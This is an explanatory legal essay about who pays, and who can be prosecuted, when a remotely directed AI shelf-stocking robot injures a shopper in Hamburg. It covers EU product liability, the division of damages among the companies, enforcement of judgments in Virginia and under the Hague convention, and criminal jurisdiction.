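Suppose the arm swings sideways into the customer's hand while reaching for a bottle. This looks like an obvious malfunction, so the customer may not need to show what happened inside the model. The directive gives the US company a defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best knowledge available while the product was under its control. However, people already know that AI models can misjudge a scene. The US company also has a defence if the defect came from the Osaka company's design or instructions, such as an instruction to move the arm faster.

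A negligence claim against the US company is harder because the customer has to identify a careless act, such as releasing a retrained model without testing it near people. The supermarket is in a weaker position than an ordinary defendant because, once a customer shows that it failed in its duty of protection, it must prove that it was not at fault. In a 1976 case about a girl who had slipped on a vegetable leaf in a shop, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that shops owe customers this duty even before they buy anything. The Hamburg supermarket would therefore want to produce its training records and stop-test results.

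Suppose the model sends a worker a query about whether the space behind a crate is clear, and the worker wrongly answers yes without looking properly. The worker is personally liable for negligence but probably cannot pay €200,000. The Manila contractor is liable as the employer unless it proves that it chose and supervised the worker with proper care, or that the injury would have happened anyway. The US company is not normally liable in this way for an independent contractor, but it might be if it controlled how the contractor's staff worked. It could also be directly at fault for giving each worker too many robots to help.

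The supermarket may also have to pay for the worker's mistake. Under the duty of protection from the vegetable leaf case, a business is liable for the carelessness of people it uses to carry out its duties, even if it chose them carefully. The supermarket did not hire the worker, but it relied on them to help run a machine among its customers, so it is reasonable to argue that the rule applies. Most German legal writers do not extend this rule to machines, so the supermarket could have to pay for a careless person in Manila but not for an equally bad decision by the model in Virginia.

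If the robot lost its internet connection, the customer has no product claim against the telecoms company, because the directive does not treat internet access as part of the robot. But the robot itself can be defective if losing its connection makes it unsafe. If it broke the EU's rules on stopping after a lost signal, the court would presume a defect. The customer's expert could test whether it stops by disconnecting it in an empty aisle, as long as nobody had changed its software since the accident.

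The US company's liability depends on where the fault occurred. The German government gives the example of an autonomous car that crashes because its navigation service suddenly fails. Both the carmaker and the navigation provider are liable if the carmaker agreed to the connection and the service caused a defect. A server crash in Virginia is similar to that failure, but a cut cable outside the supermarket is not.

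### Is the worker in Manila part of the product?

If the worker's help counts as a related service, the Osaka company may have to pay for bad advice even if it took proper care. The directive covers only "digital" services but does not define "digital".

The customer can point out that the robot cannot recover a fallen bottle without help, which arrives as data through a system built for the purpose. The preamble explains that related services belong with the product because they determine its safety as much as its physical parts do. That reasoning fits a worker's answer well, since nobody in the aisle can tell whether a person or a program told the arm to move.

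The companies can reply that the directive does not cover services as such, and that human judgement does not become a digital service just because it is sent over a network. A 2019 EU directive makes this distinction for consumer contracts, under which a translator who emails a translation is not supplying a digital service. The product liability directive does not adopt that definition, but a court could borrow it.

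The worker's judgement is probably not part of the product, as the companies argue, but the software that sends the worker the question, shows the video and acts on the answer is much easier to treat as part of it. If the video was three seconds old and the worker answered correctly for what was on the screen, the defect is in the software.

The customer can often avoid this dispute by arguing that the robot should have stayed safe despite a wrong answer. The European Parliament and Council require a machine's design to allow for foreseeable behaviour, including lapses in concentration. They also provide that a third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the injured person. A robot that pushes a crate into a hand after one careless click is arguably defective, whatever the worker's legal status.

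This argument fails if the robot had every safeguard the public could expect. Suppose it moved slowly, checked its own cameras and limited its force, but the worker took over with the joystick and pinned the customer's hand against the shelf. If no better safeguard was reasonable, the customer has only a negligence claim, and needs the record of what the worker saw and did.

### Dividing the €200,000

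When several companies are liable for the same injury, German law lets the customer collect the full amount from any one of them. The company that pays can then claim contributions from the others. Their shares depend mainly on how far each caused the injury.

Suppose the worker gave a careless answer, the model moved the arm too fast, the force limiter reacted too late, and the supermarket had ignored two earlier near misses. A court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the US company, 20% each to the Osaka company and the Manila contractor, and 10% to the supermarket. The customer collects all €200,000 from the supermarket because it is nearby and has the money.

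The supermarket's contracts cap what it can recover at €60,000 from the US company and €100,000 from the Osaka company. It has no contract with the Manila contractor, so no cap applies there. This example assumes that both caps are valid, although standard terms that restrict liability for bodily injury are often invalid under German law.

| Company | Share of responsibility | Final cost without limits | Final cost with limits | With limits, if the Manila contractor is insolvent |
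|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 50% | €100,000 | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Osaka company | 20% | €40,000 | €40,000 | €50,000 |
| Manila contractor | 20% | €40,000 | €40,000 | €0 |
| Supermarket | 10% | €20,000 | €60,000 | €90,000 |

If the Manila contractor cannot pay, German law divides its €40,000 among the other three in proportion to their own shares, which are 5:2:1. The US company would owe another €25,000, the Osaka company €10,000 and the supermarket €5,000. But the US company has already reached its limit, so the supermarket has to cover that €25,000 too. In total the supermarket pays €90,000, although its share of the responsibility was 10%.

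The customer receives €200,000 in every column, because the directive does not let a manufacturer use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. The limits in the companies' contracts only shift the loss among them. An exception to those limits for injuries to other people would save the supermarket €40,000 in this example, or €65,000 if the contractor is insolvent.

The directive lets a small software company negotiate stronger protection by having the manufacturer that builds its software into a product agree not to claim the money back from it. If the model came from a start-up with 20 employees, the Osaka company might have agreed to this before the sale. It would then bear the start-up's share itself, though the customer could still sue the start-up.

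If everyone who is liable is insolvent, the customer may get nothing. The directive allows member states to set up compensation funds for such cases, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

### How American law differs

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and the states have not settled whether software is a product. The traditional definition covers physical goods. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida addressed the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after using the company's chatbot app. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in the chatbot's messages. She also let the mother pursue claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component.

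Both parts of the ruling would help someone injured by a cloud-directed robot, because a robot arm's movement is not an idea or a message, and the company behind the model resembles a component maker. But the ruling came early in the case and doesn't bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

Calling the model a product would help a claimant less in Virginia, where product liability claims require proof of negligence or breach of warranty. So a shopper injured in Richmond would have to prove more about the US company's conduct than the customer in Hamburg.

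States also divide losses differently. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held a Tesla driver who was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, 67% responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla 33% responsible. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, and under Florida's rule Tesla owed only its share, about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. If Germany used Florida's rule, the Hamburg customer would have to collect from four companies on three continents, and would lose €40,000 if the Manila contractor was insolvent.

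### Britain's insurer-pays-first scheme

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 lets the victim of a self-driving car claim directly from the car's insurer. The victim must show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but does not have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. The insurer then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It can pay less if the victim was partly to blame.

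The scheme works well when a remote assistant gives bad advice. The car is still driving itself, so the insurer pays the victim first and deals with the assistant's employer later. If a remote worker takes over the steering, the car is no longer driving itself and the scheme doesn't apply. Compulsory motor insurance still does, but the victim generally has to prove that somebody was at fault. What an injured pedestrian has to prove can therefore depend on whether the remote worker was advising or driving, which the pedestrian is less likely to know than anyone else involved.

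Germany already has a similar scheme for road vehicles, but not for robots in supermarkets. A vehicle's keeper is normally liable even when not at fault, and must have insurance. The German government expects motor insurers to keep settling road accident claims and then recover money from the vehicle's manufacturer or the provider of a connected service.

Extending the scheme to shop robots would help the Hamburg customer a great deal. A German insurer could pay within months and take over the dispute with the companies in Osaka, Virginia and Manila, with far more money and patience than the customer has. At an invented rate of one robot in 5,000 causing a €200,000 injury each year, the average cost would be €40 per robot, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. An insurer would want real figures before setting a price, and these would be difficult to get from companies that refuse to disclose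 how often their robots need help.

### Who should bear the loss in the end?

An insurer that pays first still has to decide whom to pursue for reimbursement. In *Liability for Robots II* (2022), the economists and legal scholars Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi argue for a rule they call manufacturer residual liability. Under this rule, operators pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and victims bear the losses caused by theirs. If neither was negligent, the manufacturer pays.

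A supermarket that pays for its own negligence has an incentive to train staff and install updates, and a manufacturer that pays for the remaining accidents has an incentive to make the robot safer. Suppose a better sensor costs €300 per robot and would prevent one €200,000 injury for every 500 robots. It would save an average of €400 per robot, so a manufacturer that bears those losses will fit it. If shops bore them, the manufacturer might leave the sensor out unless buyers recognised its value and were willing to pay for it. The manufacturer also includes its expected liability costs in the price, which discourages shops from using robots where the benefit is small.

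The new directive makes manufacturers pay only for harm caused by defects, so a customer may still bear the loss if the robot was as safe as the public could expect and nobody was careless. Under the economists' rule, the manufacturer would pay in that case.

The rule is harder to apply to the Hamburg robot because it depends on separating the manufacturer from the operator, and the US company is both. It makes the model, directs the arm all day and arranges the help from Manila. Making the Osaka company pay for every accident that involved no negligence would encourage it to improve the force limiter, but it cannot retrain the model. Splitting the remaining loss between the two companies after each accident would bring back the argument over causes that the rule is meant to avoid.

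The companies could agree in advance on how to split the cost of an injury when nobody was negligent, for example 70% for the US company and 30% for the Osaka company. The split would sometimes be unfair, but it would give both companies a reason to prevent the next injury. They could adjust it when they renewed the contract, using the accident records from every shop.

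## Enforcing judgments, fines and criminal law abroad

Suppose the Hamburg court orders the US company to pay the injured customer €200,000, and the company ignores the order. German officers cannot collect the money in Virginia, so the customer should start with any money or property the company has in Germany. The supermarket probably pays the company a monthly fee for its model, which a German court can redirect to the customer. If the fee were €2,000 a month, collecting the full amount would take more than eight years, and the company would probably cut off the robot long before then. A company bank account in Dublin would be better, because Brussels I lets the customer enforce a German judgment in another member state without a new lawsuit there.

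The German dealer that imported the robot may also owe the full amount, so the customer may not need to collect from the US company.

### Taking the judgment to Virginia

If there is nobody in Europe to pay the German judgment, the customer has to ask an American court to recognise it. No treaty requires the court to do so. Many US states follow one of two model laws, from 1962 and 2005. Virginia's version is the *Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act* (2014) in the Code of Virginia.

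The customer files a lawsuit and shows that the judgment awards a sum of money, is final and enforceable in Germany, and is not a tax, fine or other penalty. The Virginia court must then recognise the judgment unless the company proves an exception, such as fraud, too little notice of the case, an agreement to settle the dispute elsewhere, or a conflict with American public policy. The judge does not reconsider whether the robot was defective.

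The company's best argument is that the Hamburg court had no jurisdiction over it, because a Virginia judge doesn't have to accept the German court's view on this. Virginia's code lists six connections to a foreign country that are always enough for jurisdiction, and an injury there is not one of them. However, one of the six is that the defendant "operated a motor vehicle or airplane in the foreign country" and the claim arose from this. The legislators were presumably thinking of a human driver, but a company whose model steers a van through Hamburg arguably operates it there.

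A shelf-stocking robot is neither a motor vehicle nor an airplane, but the list is not exclusive. The customer can argue that moving a robot's arm among German shoppers ties the company to Germany as closely as driving on a German street would. A Virginia judge seems likely to agree if the company knew where the robot was, since American courts claim jurisdiction over foreign companies on similar grounds.

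The company also has to decide early whether to appear in Hamburg. It may lose its objection to jurisdiction if it argues there that the robot was safe, but if it stays away to keep that objection, it gives up its chance to contest the defect.

The customer has up to 15 years to ask a Virginia court to recognize the German judgment. Once recognized, it has the same force as a Virginia judgment. The rules may differ if the company keeps its money in another state. Legal 500, a legal directory, notes that the 1962 model law sets no time limit and doesn't address who has the burden of proof.

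### What the Hague Judgments Convention adds

The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation, adopted the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* in 2019. A court in one member country must enforce a civil judgment from another, without reviewing the merits, if the case has one of the links that the convention lists. It may refuse only on specified grounds, such as fraud, unfair procedure or public policy. It may also refuse to enforce any part of an award that goes beyond compensation for actual loss, which would matter more to a Houston shopper awarded punitive damages than to the Hamburg customer.

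The convention has been in force since September 2023. It now binds Ukraine, Uruguay, the United Kingdom, Albania, Montenegro, Andorra and the EU except Denmark, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank's *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*). The United States signed it in March 2022 but has not ratified it, and neither Japan nor the Philippines has signed. The convention therefore doesn't help the Hamburg customer against any of the three foreign companies. If the United States ratified it after the customer sued, that would be too late, because the convention must apply between both countries when the case begins.

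Suppose instead that the model's provider is based in Manchester. The convention then applies, but its list of links differs from Virginia's:

| Link with Germany | Enough in Virginia? | Enough under the convention? |
|---|---|---|
| The company is based there | Yes | Yes |
| The claim arose from the work of its German office | Yes | Yes, unless the office is a separate company |
| The company accepted the court's jurisdiction in writing | Yes | Yes |
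| It defended the case without contesting jurisdiction | Yes | Yes, unless an objection would plainly have failed |
| It operated a motor vehicle or aircraft there, which led to the claim | Yes | Not by itself |
| The injury happened there | Perhaps | Only if the act directly causing it happened there too |

The convention's other grounds cover matters such as contracts, tenancies and trusts, which are of no use to an injured shopper.

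### Is a command from Manchester an act in Hamburg?

The last row of the table comes from Article 5(1)(j). It covers judgments on death, physical injury and damage to property if "the act or omission directly causing such harm" occurred in the country that gave the judgment, regardless of where the harm itself occurred.

The customer would argue that the arm's movement directly caused the injury, and that the arm moved in Hamburg. The Manchester company would reply that the movement was the result of its act, and that it acted where it trained the model and sent the command.

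The official explanatory report, in HCCH's *Proceedings of the Twenty-Second Session* (2023), favours the company. It describes the provision as a "narrow basis" and contrasts it with laws that also accept the place of injury. In its example, a customer sues a foreign manufacturer in the country where a product caused an injury. The judgment may not qualify if the court asked to enforce it finds that the faulty design or production happened in the manufacturer's country.

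Unlike that manufacturer, a robot's controller is still directing the machine when the injury happens. This is the customer's best answer, but it may not be enough. If the movement of every remotely controlled machine counted as an act at the place of injury, the convention's distinction between act and harm would mean little for such machines. A court would probably treat a worker's careless joystick movement as an act at the worker's desk, and poor testing of a model as an act at the company that released it.

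The customer has a better chance of enforcing a judgment abroad if it is based on a failure to warn, because the explanatory report accepts that such a failure might occur where the product was sold or used. If the company knew that its model misjudged hands near crates and never told the supermarket, the customer can argue that the failure occurred in Hamburg. The customer's lawyer should therefore ask the German court to rule on the missing warning as well as the faulty movement, because a judgment that covers only the movement may be much harder to enforce.

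The company's defence of the case in Hamburg may not count as consent either. Under the convention, failing to contest jurisdiction doesn't count against a defendant if an objection would evidently have failed. German law clearly gives Hamburg's courts jurisdiction over injuries there, which makes this ground harder to use because the company could argue that objecting was pointless.

The convention still allows enforcement under national law, but English law generally requires the company to have been present in Germany or to have submitted to the German courts. The customer might do better to sue in Manchester from the start.

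Weller (2024), in *The Jurisdictional Filters*, asks whether the convention's territorial tests still suit the digital age. A territorial test could work well for robots, because it is easy to identify where a robot arm hit someone's hand. But the convention uses the place of the act, which is much harder to identify.

### Orders to stop: *Google v. Equustek*

The customer might also want the court to forbid the US company from directing robots near shoppers until it fixes the model. Virginia's code covers only money judgments. The Hague convention can cover other final orders but not interim ones, which emergencies often require.

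Such an order can apply worldwide, as it did in a Canadian dispute. Equustek, a hardware company, accused a rival, Datalink, of using its trade secrets. Datalink's owners fled Canada and continued selling online. Google removed more than 300 Datalink websites from its Canadian search results but refused to remove them worldwide, so in 2014 a court in British Columbia ordered it to. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two, ruling that a court can restrain conduct anywhere in the world if its order would otherwise be ineffective (Gowling WLG).

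Google complied but asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. In *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), Judge Edward Davila granted a preliminary injunction against enforcement, relying on Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. Equustek filed no opposition, and the judge did not decide whether the order also violated free speech or the respect that courts owe one another.

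The Canadian Supreme Court had invited Google to ask for the order to be changed if it forced the company to break another country's law, according to the digital rights group EFF (2017). Google asked, and in 2018 the court in British Columbia refused. The court reasoned that the American ruling prevented enforcement in American courts but did not limit the court's own power over a company within its jurisdiction (*Google Inc v Equustek Solutions Inc*). The American ruling did not require Google to show the websites, so Google could obey both courts.

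The US company would have a weaker defence than Google, because Section 230 protects services that carry other people's content, and the robot's commands come from the company's own model. A German order could also be narrower than the Canadian one, covering only robots in Germany. But Google had a business in Canada to protect. A German court can fine a company up to €250,000 each time it disobeys such an order, which puts little pressure on a company with no money in Germany. Forbidding the supermarket to switch the robot on is quicker.

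### Clearview's unpaid fine

Regulators have even less help abroad than injured customers. Virginia's code excludes fines, and the Hague convention excludes administrative matters.

In May 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, a New York facial recognition company, €30.5 million for processing biometric data without a legal basis. It also issued four orders that effectively required Clearview to stop operating in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). Clearview had already left the EU market and argued that it was not subject to the fines because it had no headquarters there (CPO Magazine's *Dutch Regulator Hits Clearview AI With Large GDPR Fine*). An August 2025 update to Werner's *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection*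 (2024) reports that the company had still not paid. This is the only evidence on payment, and the update does not identify the regulators it relies on.

The Dutch authority also tried to pressure people it could reach. It warned companies that work with Clearview of "hefty fines", Fortune (2024) reports. Its chairman said it would look into holding Clearview's managers personally liable, arguing that directors are liable if they know of a violation, have the power to stop it and deliberately don't (Biometric Update). This threat may worry a director who travels to Europe on business more than one who never visits and owns nothing there.

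Pressure on local customers should work better against a robot company than against Clearview, because a robot works on a customer's premises, while Clearview can collect photographs from the internet without any European customers. German officials can order a supermarket to stop using a US company's robot, and the company then loses its fee. A company that earns €10 million a year from German shops has good reason to pay a €500,000 fine, but one that earns €50,000 may leave instead.

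### What makes a foreign company pay?

| Security | Works best for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Local assets | Judgments and fines | The company moves the money before anybody can seize it |
| Insurance | Injured people | The policy excludes the accident or has lapsed |
| Deposit | Small claims and fines | Several claims use it up |
| Local representative | Delivering documents, and collecting if it is liable too | The representative has no money |
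| Loss of market access | Regulators | The company was leaving anyway |

Insurance is probably the best protection for the customer. At the earlier invented rate of one €200,000 injury a year for every 5,000 robots, injuries from 500 robots would cost an average of €20,000 a year. The premium would also have to cover the insurer's expenses and profit. A €1 million deposit would cover five such injuries, but it would cost the company €50,000 a year if the money could otherwise earn 5%. Insurance can also cover a much larger claim if the policy limit is high enough.

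In Germany, an injured person can usually claim directly from the insurer only where insurance is compulsory, as it is for cars. For a shop robot, the Hamburg supermarket should demand proof of insurance that covers injuries in Germany, from an insurer that accepts claims there.

A deposit is more useful for fines, which insurance often doesn't cover. A regulator could hold a modest sum for fines and require insurance for injuries. Losing access to the market is a strong threat, but it doesn't compensate the customer. It may make payment less likely, because a company that has already lost its German business has less reason to pay a German judgment.

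### A shot across a state line

Criminal courts dealt with harm inflicted from a distance long before robots existed. On 11 July 1892 Andrew Bryson was shot dead in Tennessee. The evidence suggested that William Hall and John Dockery were across the border in North Carolina at the time. A jury there convicted Hall of murder and Dockery of helping him.

In 1894, the North Carolina Supreme Court overturned the convictions in *State v. William Hall and John Dockery*. It held that a person who sets a deadly force in motion legally accompanies it to the place where it takes effect. The murder had therefore happened in Tennessee, and only Tennessee could try it. The court cited an earlier case in which a shot from an American ship killed somebody on a foreign schooner in the South Pacific's Society Islands. There, the judge also placed the act where the shot struck.

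A movement command resembles the bullet because a person in one place causes a physical impact in another. The comparison is strongest for a worker in Manila who pushes a joystick, and weaker for an engineer who trained the model months earlier. In either case, German prosecutors don't need the American rule, because under Germany's criminal code an offence takes place both where the person acted and where the result occurred. They can therefore treat a negligent injury in Hamburg as a German offence.

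English courts traditionally placed an offence where it was completed. *Smith (No. 4)*, a 2004 fraud case, established that England can prosecute if "a substantial part of the offence" took place there, and later cases followed it. The Law Commission relies on this test for its view that England could probably try a remote driver based abroad.

More than one country may have grounds to prosecute. English prosecutors start by presuming that a trial should take place where most, or the most important part, of the crime or loss occurred. For the Hamburg injury, the loss favors a trial in Germany, although a worker's carelessness in the Philippines may favor one there.

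### Why the suspect may never face trial

Tennessee had jurisdiction over Hall and Dockery but could not get custody of them. After the first ruling, the sheriff arrested the two men again so that North Carolina could hand them over. In a second decision, the North Carolina Supreme Court ordered their release. The law allowed extradition only of people who had fled from another state, and the two men had not fled from Tennessee because they had not been there.

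Justice Clark dissented, arguing that under the majority's reasoning nobody could punish a mob in New Jersey that fired cannon at New York. The majority answered that legislators had to fix this gap, and North Carolina's legislators later did, according to The State's *One of the Most Unusual Cases Ever Tried in Court* (1948).

Modern extradition treaties generally don't require a suspect to have fled, but the conduct normally has to be a crime in both countries. Carelessly injuring a shopper is a crime in Germany, but in many American states it would only be grounds for a private lawsuit. Extradition requests also take time and money, and a government may refuse them. The Law Commission cites the case of Harry Dunn, a British motorcyclist killed in 2019. The United States did not extradite the driver, which caused public concern. She later pleaded guilty by video link and received a suspended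 sentence. That case involved a dispute over diplomatic immunity, but it shows that a trial can sometimes go ahead without extradition if the suspect cooperates.

Some evidence disappears before a prosecutor can ask for it. Suppose the Manila worker has 0.6 grams of alcohol per litre of blood, when Germany's usual limit for drivers is 0.5. At a typical rate of 0.15 grams an hour, the worker falls below the limit in about 40 minutes and is sober after four hours. German police would have to identify the worker and persuade Philippine police to test them within that time. A video of the worker's shift might survive, but it would be weaker proof than a test.

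It may also be unclear who was operating the machine. According to The Standard, Hong Kong barrister Albert Luk warned that an anonymous operator in another country could make an investigation nearly impossible. Logs tied to each worker's identity would help, but German inspectors cannot visit the Manila office to check whether staff share passwords.

### Whom can a prosecutor charge when no person gave the command?

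If the model moved the arm by itself, nobody can prosecute it. German criminal law doesn't punish companies either, although courts and regulators can fine a company when one of its managers commits an offence or fails to supervise staff.

The prosecutor therefore has to look for an earlier human decision. An engineer may have released the model after it failed a safety test. A manager in Virginia may have ignored reports of similar injuries, or a supermarket manager may have kept the robot running after two near misses. In each case, the prosecutor must prove that that person was careless and that proper care would have prevented the injury.

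The makers of a leather spray did not recall it despite reports that it was making people ill. In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the managers' convictions for causing bodily harm, although scientists had not identified the substance responsible. Under this precedent, a prosecutor in the Hamburg case might not need to explain exactly why the model moved the arm, as long as the evidence ruled out other causes and the managers knew that the arm was hurting people.

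Prosecutors may charge whoever is easiest to reach. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In Hamburg, the easiest person to reach would be a shop employee who had little control over the robot. That employee might deserve punishment for disabling the emergency button, but not for failing to foresee a fault that the companies had kept to themselves.

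Sometimes prosecutors will have nobody to charge. The arm may injure someone even though the engineers tested the model properly and the managers had no warning. The customer may still have a product liability claim, which doesn't depend on anyone having been careless.
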